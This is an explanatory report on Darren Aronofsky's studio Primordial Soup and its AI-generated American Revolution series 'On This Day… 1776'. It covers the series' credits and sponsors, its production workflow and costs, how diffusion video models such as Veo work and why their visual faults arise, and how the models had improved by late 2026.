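# "On This Day… 1776": Darren Aronofsky's AI-made series about the American Revolution

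## What is "On This Day… 1776", and who made it?

"On This Day… 1776" is a series of short films about the American Revolution. Human actors voice the characters, but the pictures come from AI tools, including video models, which generate moving pictures from a text description and often reference images. Its producer is Primordial Soup, a studio that the film director Darren Aronofsky founded in 2025 to make films with AI. The first episodes appeared on Time magazine's YouTube channel on 29 January 2026, in the year of the 250th anniversary of American independence.

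Until then, online AI video had mostly consisted of advertisements and rough genre pieces by newcomers, according to *Benjamin Franklin and The Battle of Brooklyn — in AI?*, a report on the launch. Aronofsky made *Black Swan* and *The Whale*, so his name brought the series far more attention than such work usually gets, most of it hostile. The headline of heise online's *AI Slop* uses a dismissive term for AI-generated material that people see as careless or worthless.

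### The launch

Liputan6's *Darren Aronofsky Releases AI Animated Series 'On This Day... 1776'* reported that the studio released a trailer and two episodes on 29 January. Episodes run three to five minutes, according to heise online. The Nightly's *Primordial Soup* noted that YouTube labels them "altered or synthetic content".

"January 1: The Flag" is about George Washington raising the Grand Union Flag on Prospect Hill, outside Boston. In an essay introducing the series, TIME described Washington visiting the irregulars who hold the high ground above the British forces and asking them to shout out where they come from. In "January 10: Common Sense", Benjamin Franklin encourages Thomas Paine, newly arrived from England, to write what others hesitate to say. Paine responds with *Common Sense*, the pamphlet that won many colonists over to independence.

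In its announcement, Primordial Soup promised a new episode every week through 2026, each timed to the 250th anniversary of the event it depicts. Bubbleblabber's *On This Day… 1776 Launches From Darren Aronofsky* says every episode comes out on the exact anniversary, but it also gives 29 January as the release date of the first two. "The Flag" reached YouTube 28 days after its anniversary and "Common Sense" 19 days after. The dates in the titles are those of the events in 1776, so the series did not begin on 1 January. The studio described the first episode as "250 years to the month", and TIME promised only that episodes would appear around the right date.

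### The credits

Primordial Soup credits Darren Aronofsky as executive producer, a title for someone who oversees a production or helps to get it made. Headlines tended to call this the director Darren Aronofsky's series, referring to his career, but Primordial Soup's announcement names no director. Lucas Sussman led the writers' room and Jordan Dykstra composed the score. *Benjamin Franklin and The Battle of Brooklyn — in AI?* lists Sussman and Ari Handel, both longtime writing partners of Aronofsky's, as executive producers alongside him. It also mentions editors, artists, directors and designers without naming them.

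The voices belong to members of SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors, voice actors and broadcasters. Nobody has named them either, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Behind DeepMind & Darren Aronofsky's AI-led short film slate* (2026) noted that the series gives no voice credits. The announcement refers to the people who generated the pictures only as "artists using generative AI tools", and to the editors, sound mixers and colourists as "the post-production team". The studio describes the staff as a global team of writers, designers and AI specialists, but few of them are named, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whose decisions a given shot reflects.

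### Time and Salesforce

According to the announcement, Primordial Soup produced the series, and Time Studios, Time magazine's film and television division, is the "distribution partner". Ben Bitonti, the division's president, also described Time Studios as a distribution home for other people's work. Dark Horizons' *Aronofsky's AI Series "1776" Draws Backlash* reported that Time Studios had licensed the series, which would mean it acquired the right to show another company's work. The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky's On This Day … 1776* reported that Time magazine commissioned the series, but the announcement does not support this.

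A commissioner orders a work and usually has a say in it as it is made, and nothing in the announcement gives Time that kind of control. Time is still easy to mistake for the commissioner, because its essay called the series "a new TIME Studios project." Time did lend the series its reputation. The announcement pairs the studio's "innovative approach" with Time's century of documenting American history, and the episodes appear on Time's own channel.

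Salesforce, the business software company, made the series possible through its "support", according to the announcement. Primordial Soup does not give a sum or explain what form the support took, but it mentions that the team worked together on Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns.

Salesforce, the sponsor, and Time, the distributor, both have ties to Marc Benioff, who co-founded Salesforce and is its chief executive. Fortune's *Salesforce Founder Marc Benioff to Buy TIME, Following Jeff Bezos Into Publishing* (2018) reported that he and his wife, Lynne, had agreed to buy Time for $190 million in cash. The couple bought it themselves, so Time is not a Salesforce subsidiary. In Fortune's *Salesforce’s Benioff says ‘no deal’ to sell Time magazine* (2024), he denied that a sale was under discussion and called himself a proud owner. This doesn't show that Benioff arranged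 the series, but it does mean that Salesforce's backing and Time's distribution were probably not independent endorsements of it.

### What Google DeepMind contributed

Accounts differ most over the role of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory and the maker of the Veo video models. eWEEK's *Darren Aronofsky Reimagines the Revolutionary War Through AI* says Primordial Soup partnered with the lab to recreate moments from the war. IT Brief New Zealand describes the series as part of a 2025 deal between the studio and the lab, but gives no source. Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported that Google DeepMind was not involved in the project. About the lab's role, the announcement says only that the series "was made in part with AI from Google DeepMind".

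The announcement and the Ars Technica report are compatible if Google DeepMind supplied tools but did not work on the episodes. On "Ancestra", the studio's first short film, the lab's staff generated footage with the director and built new functions for the film. Primordial Soup claims nothing like that for "On This Day… 1776", and credits the lab only with some of the AI. It is a fairly safe inference that the studio's artists used Google DeepMind's models and that the lab's staff did not work on the production. *Darren Aronofsky’s Company That Makes Very Bad AI Movies* (Pearl, 2026) credits a still from the series to Google DeepMind, Primordial Soup, Time and Salesforce, but a picture credit is poor evidence of who did what.

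Google DeepMind's AI produced part of the series, but the studio's announcement does not disclose which of the lab's models the artists used or how much of the series was made with them. Bubbleblabber names Veo as the model behind the pictures but does not say how it knows. Neither Time's essay nor the announcement names Veo as a model used for the series. The announcement mentions it only in the standard paragraph about Google DeepMind at the end, beside Nano Banana, which makes still images, and Lyria, which makes music. Veo is a reasonable guess, since the studio had access to it and had used it before. But the one sentence about the lab's AI would also be true if the artists had made stills with Nano Banana and animated them with another company's video model. Primordial Soup writes of "a variety of generative AI tools" and does not name the others.

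### How the studio began

Aronofsky met Demis Hassabis, now the chief executive of Google DeepMind, in 1999, when the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London invited them both to speak about the future of storytelling. Hassabis was then a video game developer, and Aronofsky had released his first feature, *Pi*, the year before. They described the meeting in an FT Weekend interview, *Could AI make a Scorsese movie?*.

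The partnership between Google DeepMind and Primordial Soup became public in May 2025 at I/O, Google's annual conference for developers, where Google also unveiled Veo 3 and an AI editing tool called Flow. TheWrap's *Darren Aronofsky’s AI-Driven Studio Primordial Soup Partners With Google DeepMind* reported that Google DeepMind gave the studio access to the new tools. The partners planned three short films, each directed by an emerging filmmaker, with Aronofsky as mentor and the lab's researchers in support. "On This Day… 1776" is a weekly series, and the studio has presented no new director as its author, so there is reason to doubt that it was part of the deal, whatever tools its artists used.

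In *Could AI make a Scorsese movie?*, Hassabis said the lab was interested because filmmakers can tell its engineers what the tools should do. He also had a scientific motive. To understand the world, an AI system needs some grasp of lighting, gravity and how liquids behave, and video can be used to test how much of this a model has learned.

The first of the three films was "Ancestra", an eight-minute short by Eliza McNitt, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 13 June 2025. It is about a mother whose child is born with a hole in its heart, and McNitt based it on her own birth. She said in shots' *How Eliza McNitt and AI connected the intimate with the infinite* that the idea took shape at the start of the collaboration with the studio and Veo.

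"Ancestra" combines live action, performed by SAG-AFTRA actors, with footage generated by Veo. *Behind “ANCESTRA”* (Mathewson, 2025), an account by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes how the generated footage was made. The team began with photographs that McNitt's father had taken on the day she was born, and had Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, describe them in close visual detail. They used these descriptions as prompts, which are the text and any images a user gives a model to specify what it should produce. Imagen, Google's image model, turned the prompts into still pictures that set the look of the film. Veo then animated the stills, using more text prompts to guide the movement.

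Text was not precise enough for everything McNitt wanted. For a scene in which the camera travels through a human body to the womb, the team built a virtual 3D body, recorded a rough version of the shot with a virtual camera, and had Veo generate new footage with the same motion. They trained Imagen further on reference images in the style they wanted, to keep the unborn baby's appearance consistent between scenes. For the birth, they filmed the actor, then marked where the baby should go in the frame, and Veo added a newborn there without changing the rest of the picture. Visual effects artists finished that shot with conventional methods.

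Mathewson, who works for the company that sells Veo, wrote that the team could use it to produce high-quality scenes "in just a few minutes". But by his own count, more than 200 people with experience of traditional filmmaking and production worked on the film, in addition to the lab's team. In *Could AI make a Scorsese movie?*, Aronofsky guessed that the crew list was almost as long as a feature film's, and attributed this to the newness of the tools. The lab was also represented among the executive producers, who included Hassabis, according to shots' *Eliza McNitt taps into maternal instincts*.

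Defector's *Darren Aronofsky’s AI Videos Are A Fitting Tribute To America, I Guess* likened "Ancestra" to a drug commercial and observed that the studio, Primordial Soup, seemed to lie low for the rest of 2025. Its next release was "On This Day… 1776". In July 2026, after several months of episodes and bad reviews, the studio was seeking $15 million from investors, according to *Darren Aronofsky’s AI-Driven Studio Primordial Soup Seeks $15 Million* (Gonzalez, 2026).

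### Why Aronofsky uses AI

Aronofsky's motto for the studio is "Make soup, not slop". He explained in *Could AI make a Scorsese movie?* that AI had shown him images unlike any he had seen before, yet he forgot them almost at once. He decided that they lacked storytelling and the emotion that comes with it. On this view, slop is the fault of the people using the tools, and experienced storytellers can fix it.

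He also thinks that film is losing its audience. In a Guardian interview quoted at length in The A.V. Club's *Darren Aronofsky calls AI tools "the new front in the war on meme culture"*, he complained that TikTok and Instagram were drawing people's attention away from stories. He said AI was spreading very fast, mostly for slop, and that filmmakers who fought it were making a mistake: "If we don't shape these tools, somebody else will." He compared AI to fire, which nobody would refuse to use just because it might burn the house down. The A.V. Club thought this justification was roundabout, and it is also incomplete. Other people's use of AI may be a reason for artists to learn it, but it doesn't show that the artists' work will be good or that their taking part will change what everyone else makes.

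In a statement carried by TheWrap, Aronofsky also compared AI to the arrival of sound, colour and visual effects, each of which let filmmakers tell stories in ways they could not before. "Ancestra" fits that argument because McNitt had in mind a journey inside the womb that no camera could make. Aronofsky said much of her film was impossible to photograph.

The argument fits "On This Day… 1776" less well, because filmmakers have long recreated the period with actors in costume. The obstacle is money, so the best case for using AI here is about cost. *Benjamin Franklin and The Battle of Brooklyn — in AI?* fairly notes that physical production can already take viewers to the eighteenth century, and that advocates of AI reply that many such productions would never get made, given the time and budget they need. Aronofsky hinted at something similar when he said that if he were 27 and making his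 first film, he would be in a room with five friends and some computers. However, he made this series later in his career and with Salesforce's backing.

The series also departs from what Aronofsky said before "Ancestra" opened. Asked whether Hollywood was right to fear AI, he said that replacing people in storytelling was science fiction, because even a single moment on a set depends on hundreds of artists and craftspeople and on the performance of a real, unique person. "Ancestra" still showed actors performing on screen, but in "On This Day… 1776", seven months later, the actors supplied only their voices.

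## Which parts were made by people, and which by AI?

People wrote the scripts, planned the shots, voiced the characters and did the post-production, while AI generated the video, according to a member of the production who spoke anonymously to Kyle Orland of Ars Technica in February 2026.

Orland's interview is the most detailed account of how the episodes were made, but its source had a stake in how the series was received. Critics were already calling it slop, and anyone on the team had good reason to stress how much human work went into it. Some shots needed many attempts, which makes the tools look unreliable but also makes the artists look diligent.

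Named sources have said much less. Primordial Soup's announcement is consistent with the outline but doesn't explain how the artists turned a script into a finished shot. The closest to a detailed account from a named person is Mathewson's description of how the studio made an earlier film, "Ancestra", but that film had live actors and Google DeepMind researchers on the team.

### The script and the plan

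An episode began with a script written by people, according to Orland's source, which fits the writers' room in the studio's credits.

The Guardian mocked the series' writing as the sort of thing ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would produce. If people wrote the scripts, the joke is wrong about their origin, though the lines may still be bad. Stilted, grandiose dialogue was common in historical drama long before chatbots, so style alone is weak evidence of who wrote a script. But "human-written" is the production's own description, and it doesn't rule out that a writer consulted a chatbot.

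Before the video model generated anything, the team then drew storyboards, which show in pictures what each shot will contain, and assembled visual references for the places and characters. They also planned the framing, including how close the camera is, where it points and who is in view. A model that receives only the words "Benjamin Franklin in a printing shop" has to fill in the face, the coat, the room and the camera angle, and it may fill them in differently next time. A reference image settles some of those choices in advance.

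AI may have helped make the references too. The team on "Ancestra" based its look on AI-made stills. They also used the models to generate a range of possible shots, which they organised by mood, colour and emotion. If the artists on "On This Day… 1776" worked similarly, AI helped design the series as well as generate its moving pictures, and people contributed to the design largely by describing what they wanted, comparing the results and choosing among them.

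### Generating the shots

The artists generated the episode one shot at a time. They gave the model a prompt, looked at the clip, and either kept it or tried again. Orland's source said a shot might come out right on the first take, the 12th or the 40th.

If the shots in a four-minute episode averaged five seconds, the episode would need 48 of them. At 12 takes each, the artists would generate 576 clips, or 48 minutes of footage, and throw away 44 minutes of it. The real averages are unknown, but this example shows why choosing between clips could take up so much of the artists' time.

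The source thought that working with a video model was more like live-action filming than animation. In conventional animation, artists control a figure's movement directly, by drawing it or posing a computer model, so if an arm is in the wrong place, they move it. A director on a set has less direct control. They explain what they want, the actors and crew attempt it several times with slightly different results, and the director and editor later pick the best attempt. Similarly, an artist using a video model asks for a result and then judges what comes back.

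Comparing the model to an actor works for describing how clips are chosen, but it overstates what the model can do. An actor can repeat a performance and change only the last line, whereas a new clip that fixes a hand can also distort a face. Text is also an imprecise way to direct movement, and there is no public record of whether the artists guided the model with sample footage, as the "Ancestra" team did.

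In its announcement, the studio Primordial Soup wrote that artists using generative AI tools "animated" the series, while heise online reported that the visuals are entirely AI-generated, with several tools. Both descriptions are defensible, since the finished pictures contain no filmed actors but the artists did not construct the movement frame by frame.

Primordial Soup's job advertisements give some idea of what these artists do, although they describe the studio's work in general and don't mention the series. *Generative Artist* describes a job taking charge of "the generative layer of our hybrid production pipeline, from concept to final output", working directly with directors and producers, and keeping characters and settings consistent across many shots or episodes. Applicants should know Veo or competing tools such as Runway, Seedance, Kling and Luma, and know when not to use them.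 The studio strongly prefers people with a background in filmmaking or visual effects who are familiar with lighting, framing and the pacing of an edit.

### Editing, effects, sound and colour

Once the artists had usable clips, people edited them, added effects and music, mixed the sound and corrected the colour. The announcement and Orland's source largely agree on this, though Primordial Soup doesn't mention visual effects.

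In a film like this, editors can also cut around things the model does badly. When King George snatches a paper from an aide's hand, the episode shows a series of jump cuts instead of one continuous movement, which Inverse's reviewer blamed on the limits of the technology. The reviewer was guessing from watching the episode, but the guess is reasonable. Two people and an object changing hands are hard for a model to render consistently, and cutting up the action means that no single clip has to show all of it. The same reviewer complained of constant captions identifying the characters, whose faces were otherwise hard to tell apart. The editors seem to have used both the cuts and the captions to make up for flaws in the images.

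Effects artists can also repair or combine clips. For "Ancestra", they used conventional software to layer several generated images and videos into a view from inside a hatching crocodile egg. When a shot is nearly right, a production can therefore either generate more takes or pay someone to fix the flawed one.

### The voices

The production used AI voices only as temporary tracks, according to Orland's source. Members of SAG-AFTRA recorded the voices in the finished episodes.

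Animation studios have long used temporary dialogue, often read by a member of staff, so that the editor can judge how long a character needs to be on screen and where a pause should fall. A synthetic voice does this job cheaply, and the writers can change a line without calling an actor back. The performance doesn't have to be good, because the audience will never hear it. Hiring actors for the final version let the studio present the series as work performed by union members. A later section covers their terms.

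In each performance, the voice still comes from an actor, while the face and body come from the model and the artist who picked the take. Inverse argued that even Meryl Streep reading the lines would not help, because "AI can’t generate a good actor". If the actors recorded after the editor had fixed the timing, they also had to fit their delivery to gestures and pauses that someone else had chosen. Neither the studio nor Orland's source has made clear whether the recording came before or after that edit.

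### How long an episode took

Orland's source said each few-minute episode took "weeks" to make. Generating a single clip may take only minutes, but the weeks must also include writing, planning, rejected takes and post-production.

Time posted the tenth episode, in which Thomas Jefferson fights George III in the style of Japanese animation, on 30 June 2026, according to TIME's (2026) video description. The eight episodes after the first two therefore took 152 days to come out, an average of one every 19 days, although the studio had promised one a week. Release dates are only a rough guide to working time, because a team can work on several episodes at once or hold a finished one back for an anniversary. But the pace is consistent with each episode taking weeks to make, and it suggests that the studio did not have enough people working in parallel to finish one every week. Built In, a jobs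 site, lists Primordial Soup as having 14 employees, although the studio also hires artists on contract.

### Was it cheap?

The source also claimed that the series cost far less than filming on location would have. This is easy to believe, since filming Washington on Prospect Hill would require a hill without modern buildings, a crowd of costumed extras, period weapons, and transport and meals for everyone.

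However, the production has not disclosed a budget, so nobody outside it can say how much it saved. Working that out would require the full cost of an episode, including the writers, artists, actors, post-production team and software. The software cost should include discarded takes, because a shot that works on the 40th attempt requires 40 generations. It should also count free or discounted tools at their normal price. Google DeepMind gave the studio access to new tools under their 2025 partnership, and if the series benefited from that, its accounts would understate what another filmmaker would pay.

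The cost of AI should also be compared with that of realistic alternatives. Few people would pay for a location shoot with crowds and battles to make a four-minute YouTube video. A producer would more likely use conventional animation, a few actors in a studio, or a narrator speaking over paintings and documents. AI could be much cheaper than filming on location and still cost more than some of these.

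The few public figures suggest that labour was a substantial expense. A listing for an *AI Artist* at Primordial Soup, a contract job with nearly the same description as the other advertisement, gives pay of 82,000 to 164,000 without a currency or period, and the range may be the job board's estimate. If it means dollars a year, an artist costs roughly $1,600 to $3,200 a week. Five artists working on an episode for three weeks would then cost about $24,000 to $47,000, excluding other staff and software. The number of artists and weeks are assumptions, so this total is an illustration, not an estimate of the budget.

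The studio's fundraising is less useful for estimating the series' budget. Gonzalez reported that the studio had sold a little over $11 million of the $15 million in shares it was offering in July 2026, but that money is for the whole company, and the filing came almost six months after the series began. "Ancestra" doesn't offer a budget to compare either, because Mathewson gave none for it.

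## How does a video model make a shot, and why do its faults look as they do?

A video model such as Veo starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a clip that fits the prompt remains. It computes the pictures directly, rather than building a head, a coat or a printed page and then filming them. Many of the oddities that reviewers spotted in the first episodes of "On This Day… 1776" probably result from this.

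This section uses Veo as its example because Google has documented it, though the artists may have made many of the shots with other models. The causes suggested below are therefore inferences from how such models work, and nobody outside the production can confirm them for a particular clip.

### From noise to pictures

An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames. At 1280 by 720 pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel, that is about 531 million numbers. Google's *Veo*, a technical report on the Veo 3 model, explains that the system therefore compresses video into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents, and does most of its processing on those.

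The compressing network is an autoencoder. One half shrinks the video, the other half expands the result back into frames, and training pushes the expanded version to resemble the original. Google doesn't give Veo's compression ratio. In a common design among openly published models, each point in the compressed version holds 16 numbers and covers a patch of eight by eight pixels over four frames. At that ratio, the eight-second clip would shrink to about 11 million numbers, a 48th of its original size. Some information has to be lost, most likely fine detail.

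A second network learns to remove noise. During training, the engineers take the latents of a real clip, mix in random noise, and adjust the network until it can separate the two. In the standard form of the method, published in 2020, the noisy version is

z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

where x stands for the clean latents, n for the noise, and a for a number that runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (nothing but noise). The network receives z, the noise level and a caption describing the clip, and has to estimate n. Training makes the squared error of that estimate as small as possible. Google hasn't published the exact version that Veo uses.

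The captions connect words to pictures. Google's Gemini models help write them at several levels of detail, so one clip might come with both "a man speaking" and a full description of his clothes and the lighting. After the network has trained on many captioned clips of men in tricorne hats, the words "tricorne hat" push its estimate towards shapes that look like one.

To make a new clip, the system starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise on each pass. Early passes settle large features, such as where a figure stands and where the light comes from, and later ones fill in edges and texture. The prompt and any reference images steer the process throughout. Many image and video models also compute each pass twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference. This makes the picture match the prompt more closely but can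 also make it glossy and over-saturated. Google doesn't say whether Veo does this.

The network processes the whole clip at once rather than frame by frame. It can relate a face near the start to the same face near the end, which is why people in these clips usually stay recognisable for eight seconds. When the noise is gone, the second half of the autoencoder expands the latents into frames. Veo 3 generates sound in the same way, removing the noise from sound and picture together, so one process produces both speech and lip movements.

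Each request starts from different noise, so the same prompt produces a different clip. A retake that fixes one fault can therefore introduce another. Users can set a seed, a number that determines the noise, but Google's developer guide *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* warns that this "doesn't guarantee determinism".

### What artists could control in January 2026

When the series launched, Google's newest video model was Veo 3.1, which Gallegos and Iljic had announced in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (2025). The model made clips of four, six or eight seconds, but only eight-second clips could use reference images or have a resolution above 720p.

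Besides the text, the user could steer Veo in four main ways. They could supply a still picture as the first frame, and Veo would animate it. They could supply the last frame as well, and Veo would fill in the movement between the two. They could give it up to three reference images for the look of a person, object or style. Or they could extend an existing Veo clip, and the model would continue the action from the clip's final second.

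These controls help most with consistency, but each has a gap. One picture each of Benjamin Franklin, Thomas Paine and the room they meet in would use up all three reference images. A front view of Franklin doesn't show the back of his coat, so that can still change from shot to shot. Extension relies only on the last second of video, so if a character has turned away by then, the model has no view of the face to work from. According to the guide, Veo also can't properly continue a voice that is absent from that second.

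*Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* (Wong, 2026) announced an update to the reference-image feature two weeks before the series launched. The update was meant to keep characters more consistent between settings and let users reuse objects and backgrounds across scenes. It also added sharper 1080p and 4K output through upscaling, which enlarges a finished clip and adds detail. The artists may well have made the first two episodes before they had these improvements.

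### Why short shots are easier

An anonymous source on the production told Orland that artists keep shots short because they have to start again if one thing goes wrong in a 20-second clip. The chance of something going wrong in eight seconds is "a lot lower", the source said (Orland, 2026, *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea*).

The difference is larger than it sounds. Suppose each second of generated video has an independent 20% chance of containing a fault that spoils the take. A take of n seconds is then clean with probability 0.8ⁿ, and getting a clean one takes 1/0.8ⁿ attempts on average.

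| Length of shot | Chance that a take is clean | Average takes needed | Seconds generated for 20 usable seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 41% | 2.4 | 49 |
| 8 seconds | 17% | 6 | 119 |
| 20 seconds | 1.2% | 87 | 1,735 |

An artist who builds a 20-second passage from eight-second shots has to generate about two minutes of video. To make the same passage as a single shot, the artist has to generate about 29 minutes, nearly 15 times as much.

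The 20% figure is invented, and real faults are not independent. Some shots, such as a crowd or a fight, are hard throughout, while others are easy. A poor reference image can also spoil every take. The source's figures suggest that difficulty varies between shots. With the numbers above, about one eight-second shot in nine would need more than 12 takes, and fewer than one in a thousand would reach a 40th. If the source meant "the 40th take" literally, and it happened more than very rarely, some shots must have been much harder than average.

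The sum also ignores the fact that editors can use only the good part of a flawed take, which makes long takes less wasteful than the table implies. Nor does it include the risk that a face or a room will change at each cut between short shots. The source thought a two-hour film would be harder to keep consistent than a three-minute one, and gave this as one reason for making a series of shorts.

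The short shots add up to what Johnston, in *Darren Aronofsky's AI American Revolution Is Even Worse Than It Looks*, called a montage of tableaus, mostly close-ups of one man with a gentle pan or zoom. The New Republic noted that the series has few establishing shots, the wide views that show where everyone is. A wide view puts many small faces, hands and objects on screen at once, and the model can get any of them wrong.

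### The garbled pamphlet

The best-known fault in the series is a garbled word. Paine addressed *Common Sense* to "the inhabitants of America" on its title page, but in the trailer "America" comes out as something like "Aamerledd". The historian Mateusz Fafinski was among those who noticed, according to Futurism's *Independence Slop*.

Video models were known to be bad at lettering. Google, discussing whether criminals could misuse Veo 3, described it as "still poor at generating text". Compression is probably part of the cause. If "AMERICA" were 150 pixels wide on screen, each letter would be about 21 pixels wide, and under the common arrangement described earlier it would cover fewer than three points across in the compressed video. Mistakes in lettering are also easier to notice than a misshapen leaf, because a misplaced stroke turns an R into a different letter or none at all. And the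 network is trained to produce shapes like those in its training clips, with no separate check on spelling.

Both Johnston and PC Gamer's *Darren Aronofsky wages war on art* describe the word as morphing, which suggests that it was readable at first and became garbled as the shot went on. That would fit a clip that began from a still picture with correct lettering. Image models were already better at text than video models, so an artist could have made a good title page as a still and given it to the video model as the first frame. The model may then have lost the spelling once the page or the camera moved. If so, the problem was less spelling than keeping the letters the same from frame to frame. An effects artist could have covered the fault with a typeset page in post-production.

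### Skin and wrinkles

Reviewers described the faces as rubbery or waxen. In a profile view of King George III, The New Republic found a crisp ear, a blurry and scaly cheek, and a forehead with no pores, only fine lines like those on a banknote portrait.

In general terms, pores can go missing because they are among the smallest details in a face, which compression tends to remove. Noise removal can also smooth the skin. When many different arrangements of pores would fit the same noisy picture, the estimate with the smallest squared error is close to their average, and averaging many fine textures produces a smooth surface. Later passes are supposed to restore texture, but they don't always restore enough. Training clips with heavy make-up or retouching could have a similar effect, though Google hasn't published a list of its dataset's contents.

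The engraved lines are harder to explain. The artists may have used portraits as references, and the model may have copied the brushwork or engraving along with the likeness. Upscaling could also be the cause, because software that adds detail to a smooth forehead has to invent it, and may produce a pattern that looks like neither skin nor anything else. Both explanations are guesses. The New Republic's comparison with money fits the first, but the lines would look like engraving whatever caused them.

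Johnston saw wrinkles appear and disappear within a shot, "like instant Botox", and the Guardian's *Requiem for a film-maker* described them shifting in colour and depth. In conventional computer animation, an artist attaches each wrinkle to a digital model of the head, and it stays there however the head turns. A video model has no such head, so it has to produce a matching wrinkle in every frame, in the right place and under changing light, from compressed numbers that barely record it. Compression preserves a large feature such as a nose better than a faint line.

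The subject made the problem worse because, as The Guardian pointed out, the revolution was largely the work of older men, so the episodes are full of lined faces in close-up. The same review complained that many shots show characters from behind. Hiding the face is a sensible way to avoid the problem, but these shots could also be an ordinary choice of framing.

### Hands, heads and movement

*Darren Aronofsky's New AI Series About the Revolutionary War Looks Like Dogshit* reports that viewers who pause the second episode can find strangely deformed hands on people in the background. Hands are difficult because the fingers bend separately and hide one another, so a hand has a huge number of correct shapes and far more nearly correct ones. Background hands are also tiny, and one 24 pixels across would cover about three points by three in the common arrangement.

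The way artists choose takes probably contributed as well. An artist choosing among a dozen takes will look at Franklin's expression before looking at a stranger behind him. If the take with the best performance has a bad hand at the edge of the frame, the artist may still keep it, and few people will notice the hand at normal speed.

PC Gamer noted that Franklin's eyes bulge slightly as he leans towards the camera. When a real head comes closer, perspective determines exactly how much each part appears to grow. The model has learned only roughly how such movements look, so the eyes can grow a little faster than the skull around them. The New Republic found that King George's head moves in twitches, and that the series manages natural head movement only in extreme close-up or slow motion. Both make the task easier, because a close-up gives the face more of the compressed data and slow motion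 reduces the change from one frame to the next.

Actions that involve two people and an object are harder still, which probably explains the jump cuts when the king snatches a paper. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists "complete consistency throughout complex scenes or those with complex motion" as a remaining challenge. But fast cutting runs through the whole series, including shots of ropes, flags and old books where nothing difficult happens, so some of it must be style. Veo 3 itself also tends to produce frequent cuts and dramatic angles, according to the technical report. A jump cut could therefore be the editor's stylistic choice, something the model produced, or the editor's way to hide the model's mistake.

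The camera work has a similar mix of causes. The A.V. Club complained in *Darren Aronofsky, Google DeepMind, and Salesforce proudly present an AI-merican Revolution* that AI can only generate "two approximations of camera movements". Google's guide for Veo 3.1 gives examples of aerial views, tracking shots, shots through a character's eyes and several others, so the complaint is wrong about the technology, though it is fairer as a description of the episodes. A slow push towards a standing man is one of the safest requests an artist can make, because almost nothing in the scene has to move.

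Kotaku, in an otherwise scornful review, granted that the episodes tell a linear story "without any major glitches". Most of the faults above are small, and viewers found several of them by pausing or looking closely. Nobody reported a third arm or a soldier melting into a wall, presumably because the artists had discarded such takes.

### Lips that don't fit the voices

The New Republic also found the voices "bizarrely mismatched" with the mouths. This more likely comes from combining the video model with recorded actors than from another weakness in the model itself.

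Veo 3.1 generates a character's voice and mouth movements together, from a line the user writes in the prompt. The developer guide lists text, images and earlier Veo clips as inputs, but not a recording of an actor. If the artists used Veo 3.1 for a speaking shot, they would have had to discard the generated voice and dub the actor's performance over mouth movements made for a different voice, though the words would match.

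Small timing errors are enough to spoil the effect, because viewers can see lips close for the sounds m, b and p. At 24 frames a second, an actor who reaches the m in "America" three frames late is an eighth of a second behind the picture.

Separate lip-sync software can redraw a mouth to fit a recording, and some other companies' video tools accepted audio. The production may have used one of these and got a poor result. Veo 3.1 on its own would produce the mismatch that the reviewer saw, but without knowing the production's tools, it is impossible to say whether that was the cause.

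### How much better were the models by December 2026?

Video models improved quickly during the year the series appeared. By December 2026, the newest models had largely eliminated waxy skin and features that morph within a shot, and their lip-sync was much better. They were also better at lettering, complicated actions and keeping faces consistent between shots, but users still complained about problems with all three.

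The most visible change is in clip length. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5, from TikTok's owner, on 31 July. The model generates up to 30 seconds in a single pass and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, also reaches 30 seconds, at 4K, according to TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash followed on 5 November with clips of three to 15 seconds. Its price is 30% lower than before, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026).

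Longer clips are indirect evidence of fewer faults. To use two invented rates, a model with a 20% chance of failure per second would produce a clean 30-second take about once in 800 attempts. With a 2% chance, it would produce one 55% of the time, and an artist would need fewer than two attempts on average. Companies can advertise a length at which users rarely get good results, but a 30-second mode would have little commercial use if the fault rate were anywhere near 20% per second.

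Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported that the new model morphs less, keeping characters, objects and scenes steadier from the first frame to the last and drifting less as the camera moves. Its speech is also more natural and its lip-syncing better. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese comparison of four models from 15 November 2026, noted that launch videos now show skin texture fine enough to make out the pores. Companies use their best clips in launch videos, so ordinary users will see this detail less consistently.

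The same article lists the complaints creators still had. A lead character's face changes into someone else's between shots. The model copies product reference images badly. Noodles twist unnaturally when someone lifts them with chopsticks, Chinese characters on shop signs turn into gibberish, and fights lack force. Chinese writing is a harder test than the word "America", because it has thousands of characters and many differ by only a stroke or two, so an English title page would probably come out better. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May for an earlier version of Google's model, also lists perfectly accurate text as a challenge, along with complex motion and complete consistency throughout edits.

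Published tests are of limited help in measuring any of this. For Veo 3, Google had people compare its clips with those from rival models, using 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound from a Meta test set. Veo 3 came first for overall preference and for following the prompt. DoNews reported that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash reached the top of two rankings on Arena, where users vote between the outputs of competing models. These comparisons show which model people prefer, but a clip with a misspelled sign can still win. They also don't measure how many seconds of video an artist has to generate for each usable second, which is the number that matters most to a production like this one.

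Newer tools also make faults easier to fix. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends Gemini Omni Flash as the default, and Veo 3.1 mainly for particular features such as control of the last frame. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* explains that a user can describe a change in ordinary words, and the model applies it while keeping the rest of the clip. An artist whose take is good except for one hand can now ask for a new hand. The face may still change a little because of the limit on "complete consistency throughout edits", but the artist no longer has to either accept the bad hand or generate a whole new clip and hope for a better result.

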